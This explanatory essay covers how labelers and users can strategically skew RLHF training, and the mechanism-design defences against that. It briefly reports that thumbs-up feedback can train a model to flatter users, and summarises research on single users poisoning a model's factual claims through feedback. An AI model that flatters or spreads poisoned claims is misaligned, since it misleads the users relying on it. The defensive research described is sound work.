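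Some labelers have a motive to vote strategically. Mercor recruits professionals to teach models to do their work, and Katya had already lost work to AI. Someone in her position might want the model to turn out badly, though she liked the labeling job and there is no sign that she did it dishonestly.

Users are more likely to care how a model behaves. When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would shut down its model GPT-4o, users protested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that paying users could keep the model and that OpenAI would consider how many people used it in deciding when to retire it (Fortune, 2026). Under that rule, a fan could help keep the model available by using it more than they needed to. A political campaign, or a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products, would have a stronger reason to influence training.

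### Exaggerating one comparison at a time

A labeler who makes many comparisons can exaggerate by choosing the same way too often.

Suppose three labelers each compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions. The answers in each pair differ only in whether they end with a warning to see a doctor. Two labelers each prefer the version without a warning 30 times. The third finds most warnings tiresome and honestly prefers the version without one 60 times, so that version wins 120 of the 300 comparisons. If the reward model learns only that labelers prefer warnings overall, and the developers train the answering model to give whichever version scores higher, the answering model will always add a warning.

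The third labeler expects this and would rather the model never give a warning than always give one. The versions without a warning need 151 wins for a majority, and the other two labelers supply 60, so the third must supply 91. The third labeler reverses the model's behaviour by choosing the version without a warning in 31 pairs where the warning was useful. This is compensatory voting, and the calculation is the same as the fifth cake judge's.

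Rejecting the warning all 100 times would also work, and the labeler wouldn't need to know anything about the others. But an auditor is more likely to notice a labeler who never likes a warning.

The change would be less abrupt in practice, because a reward model can learn that some questions need a warning more than others, and developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still treats strategic labelers as an unsolved problem, partly because reward models combine conflicting preferences much as a Borda count does.

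### Why ordinary training methods are not strategyproof

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which k labelers each compare n pairs of answers. Each labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. Labelers choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, so someone with a stronger preference chooses more consistently. A strategic labeler picks false weights and labels as if they were real. The developer wants the model that gives the labelers the greatest total satisfaction.

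A training method is strategyproof in this setting if no labeler can get a model they like better by using false weights, whatever the other labelers do.

Maximising total satisfaction fails this test. One proof uses two labelers and two features, such as brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. The model can answer in one of two styles.

| | Style A | Style B |
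|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to the first labeler | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second labeler | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer chooses style A. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike warmth exactly as much as the second likes it. Their weights for warmth then cancel out, the developer chooses style B, and the first labeler gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

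Some newer methods are meant to protect minorities by maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeler, but a labeler can manipulate them with the same lie. Suppose the second labeler gives brevity and warmth a weight of one half each. Style A is then worth 0.5 to both labelers, while style B is worth only 0.375 to the second, so the developer should choose A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth, style A appears worthless to them, and the developer chooses B.

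In the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the value of the result. Suppose style A is worth 0.01 to each of 100 labelers and nothing to one more, who gets 0.01 from style B. Style B also has plenty of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the last labeler answers as though that feature were worth just over 1 to them, style B appears to win, and the total real value to all labelers falls from 1 to 0.01. This works only if the other 100 are so close to indifferent that they choose style A barely more than half the time.

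### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method gives k labelers at most 1/k of the greatest total satisfaction possible.

Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. A compromise style is worth 0.99 to all ten, so it gives a total of 9.9, while any one labeler's favourite gives about 1. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule without a lottery has to follow one labeler. That labeler will choose their own favourite, and the group will get about a tenth of what the compromise would give. Picking the labeler by lottery doesn't help, because each of the ten would choose their own favourite over the compromise.

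This limit applies when preferences can take any form. A developer can do better if preferences have a helpful structure, such as the single-peaked preferences that make a median strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this idea in their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most likely.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately, from that labeler's own comparisons.
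2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
4. Give each possible model the lowest score that those margins of error allow, and choose the model whose lowest score is highest.

In the medical example, a labeler's weight for warnings is the natural logarithm of the number of warnings chosen divided by the number rejected. Two labelers have a weight of ln(70/30), or 0.85, and the third has an honest weight of ln(40/60), or −0.41, so the mean is 0.43. The false labels change the third weight to ln(9/91), or −2.31, which lowers the mean to −0.21 but leaves the median at 0.85. A developer who averaged the weights would therefore drop the warnings.

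The method's guarantee depends on the assumption that the developer can change each feature of the model without affecting the others. A separate median vote then decides whether the model should have more or less of each feature. The two styles in the table break this assumption because the model can become briefer only by becoming less warm. A labeler might then lie about one feature to influence the other.

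Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Errors in the estimates can make a weak liking look like a dislike, and a labeler may exaggerate to prevent that. The upper bound on what a labeler can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound is higher if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some kinds of behaviour the model could learn.

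There is also a limit on how far the model falls short of the best possible one. Leaving out terms that change slowly, and writing d for the number of features and c for a constant, it is

shortfall ≤ c × √(d/k) + c × k × √(d/n)

Adding labelers reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the total number of comparisons is eight times as large.

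The first part also relies on the median opinion being close to the average one. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly dislike warnings, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% strongly like them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many labelers the developer hires. The model would leave out warnings even though they add to the labelers' total satisfaction.

### How well the theory fits paid labeling

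Strategyproofness protects against a labeler who knows what everyone else will choose and cares only about the trained model. Katya did not know who the client was or what her first project was for, and she needed the money for rent.

Each person also has little influence in a large labeling project. One analysis of Community Alignment, a public collection of people's preferences between AI answers, used data from 2,387 labelers. If each had made the same number of comparisons, one person would have contributed about 0.04% of the data. The risk is greater when a developer asks a dozen specialists about a narrow subject in which they have a professional interest, or when an organized group gets many of its members hired.

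Ordinary training may also be harder to exploit than the worst cases suggest. The same analysis, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), gives conditions under which simply pooling labels is strategyproof. Labelers must always choose the answer they prefer, rather than just choosing it more often. The features must capture everything they care about, and the requests in training must resemble the ones users make later. Under these conditions, the trained model serves people as well, on average, as if it picked a labeler at random for each request and followed that person's choice. Labelers have no reason to lie in such a lottery, because each person's label matters only if that person is picked.

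This is compatible with the earlier result, because Kleine Buening and colleagues' labelers exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they would if they were honest, and people who are already perfectly consistent can't do that. But the lottery disappears if developers then train the model to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, as they did in the medical example.

A lottery can also treat minorities badly. If 95 labelers slightly prefer an answer that would do great harm to the other five, the model gives that answer 95% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much satisfaction can be lost this way. When they calculated the loss from people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, it was limited in all four cases. They simulated the training, so the calculation estimates how much satisfaction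 would be lost under a lottery, but not how often labelers would lie without one.

### Paying for careful and honest comparisons

Carelessness is the more common problem, and for that reason much of the research on paying labelers is about effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out two difficulties in checking effort. Honest people can disagree about which answer is better, so there is usually no correct label to check against. The trained model's performance is also a poor guide to any one labeler's effort, because it depends on everyone's work and is known only much later.

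One solution is to hide *golden questions*, which have a clear right answer, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to labelers who pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove that adding golden questions helps less than it would if labelers kept their effort constant, because a labeler who is sure to pass can relax until failure becomes a real possibility again. At constant effort, the test result would quickly become almost certain. When labelers adjust their effort, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 25 to 100 cuts it by about 58%.

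Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of check on 90 people recruited online. One was an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The other, a golden question, was an ordinary-looking comparison whose answer a reward model predicted with very high confidence. People who passed the golden questions were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed, and this gap was larger than for the obvious instructions. The experiment shows that golden questions can identify careful labelers, but it doesn't show that the bonus makes people careful.

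A strategic labeler could easily pass such a test. Golden questions have obvious answers, so someone who wants to change how a model handles warnings can answer those questions honestly and lie only when the choice is close.

Peer prediction can cover close choices too, because it compares labelers with one another. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts it to comparisons. Suppose a labeler honestly thinks answer A is better than answer B. A third answer, C, is then more likely to beat B than to beat A. If the labeler reports that A is better, the developer adds 2 points if a second labeler prefers C to B, and subtracts 2 if a third labeler prefers C to A. If those chances are 60% and 40%, the honest report earns an average of

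2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 points

Reporting that B is better reverses the comparison and earns −0.4. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

Most schemes of this kind guarantee honest labelers only a higher average score. If a labeler earns a bonus for reaching a certain score, lying might still improve their chance of getting it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) introduces a scheme that removes this problem when there are only two possible reports, as in a comparison. No earlier scheme did so without strong assumptions.

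As with other peer prediction, a large stake in the result can outweigh these payments. If the participants are companies or interest groups, a developer could instead charge each one for the loss its report causes the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach for combining several parties' reward models. In the example with two styles, lying raises the first labeler's satisfaction by 0.25 but lowers the second labeler's by 0.5, so a charge of 0.5 would leave the first labeler worse off for lying. The developer would have to express satisfaction in money, and it is hard to imagine charging hourly workers this way.

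### Dropping or reweighting labelers

Developers can also remove labelers who seem unreliable. Scale AI kept spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Other files listed people the company had banned by mistake.

Removing inconsistent labelers can change what the model learns, even if nobody has lied. People can be inconsistent because they are tired, the question is hard or they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports an analysis of two existing datasets in which leaving out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Whoever sets the cutoff for removing labelers therefore has far more influence than a typical labeler, and could use it strategically.

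A gentler option is to adjust each labeler's weight over time. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose basing the weights on how accurate labelers' earlier feedback was, so that someone who lies now loses influence later. This requires a way to measure accuracy. Measuring it by agreement with the majority would reward labelers for guessing what others will say, as it can in grant review.

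### Feedback from users who want to steer the model

Users also supply training data when they click thumbs-up buttons or make side-by-side choices like those *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, so users' conversations can have an influence even if they click nothing. Unlike hired labelers, users choose their own questions, so someone with an agenda can concentrate on one subject.

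Ignoring users would avoid this but lose useful information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that people's reactions reveal problems that AI judges miss.

Sincere feedback can also train a model to flatter users. The newsletter Tech Rundown quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that a model starts "sucking up to you" if developers simply boost the answers that get a thumbs-up. Users who upvote flattery because they enjoy it are rating honestly, so a strategyproof rule would not solve this problem.

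Users can also attack a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which feedback from a single ordinary user changed what a model told everyone, including its factual claims. The researchers didn't observe an attack on a commercial product, and a developer that limits each account's influence would be harder to attack.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates upper limits on the damage an attacker can do by repeatedly adjusting false data as a model learns. The tests included a simple reward model trained on public helpfulness ratings. A large commercial system is much more complicated, so its developer couldn't rely on the same limits, but could still compare the model before and after each round of feedback and investigate any sudden change on a subject that only a few accounts had rated.

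### A procedure for collecting comparisons

1. **Choose who labels.** Recruit through several channels, and ask about employers, investments and campaigns that would give someone a stake in the model. Cap the number of comparisons per person. If different groups should have a certain share of the influence, fix those shares before any labels arrive.

2. **Tell labelers what their role is.** Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Labelers can apply the developer's own standards to new cases, provide evidence about some question, or have the authority to decide what the model should do. The role determines what a sincere answer is. Someone hired to apply a style guide shouldn't vote their politics, but someone chosen to represent the public may be there for exactly that. Don't show labelers one another's choices or running totals.

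3. **Assign pairs at random.** Randomise which answer appears first, and don't let labelers pick subjects or skip freely. Give each person pairs that cover all the behaviours in question, and give some pairs to several people.

4. **Combine the answers in more than one way.** Keep a private record of who chose what. Compare the pooled result with the median of the labelers' separately estimated preferences. If the two point in opposite directions, find out whether a few people hold strong views or are exaggerating before training on either.

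5. **Audit care and strategy separately.** Use golden questions and repeated pairs to check for carelessness. To check for strategy, tell a random group of labelers, truthfully, that some of their choices will not train any model, and compare those choices with the ones other labelers make on the same pairs. Retrain a small reward model without each recruitment channel to see whether one of them is driving a result. Let people respond before removing them, and check how the removals change the outcome.
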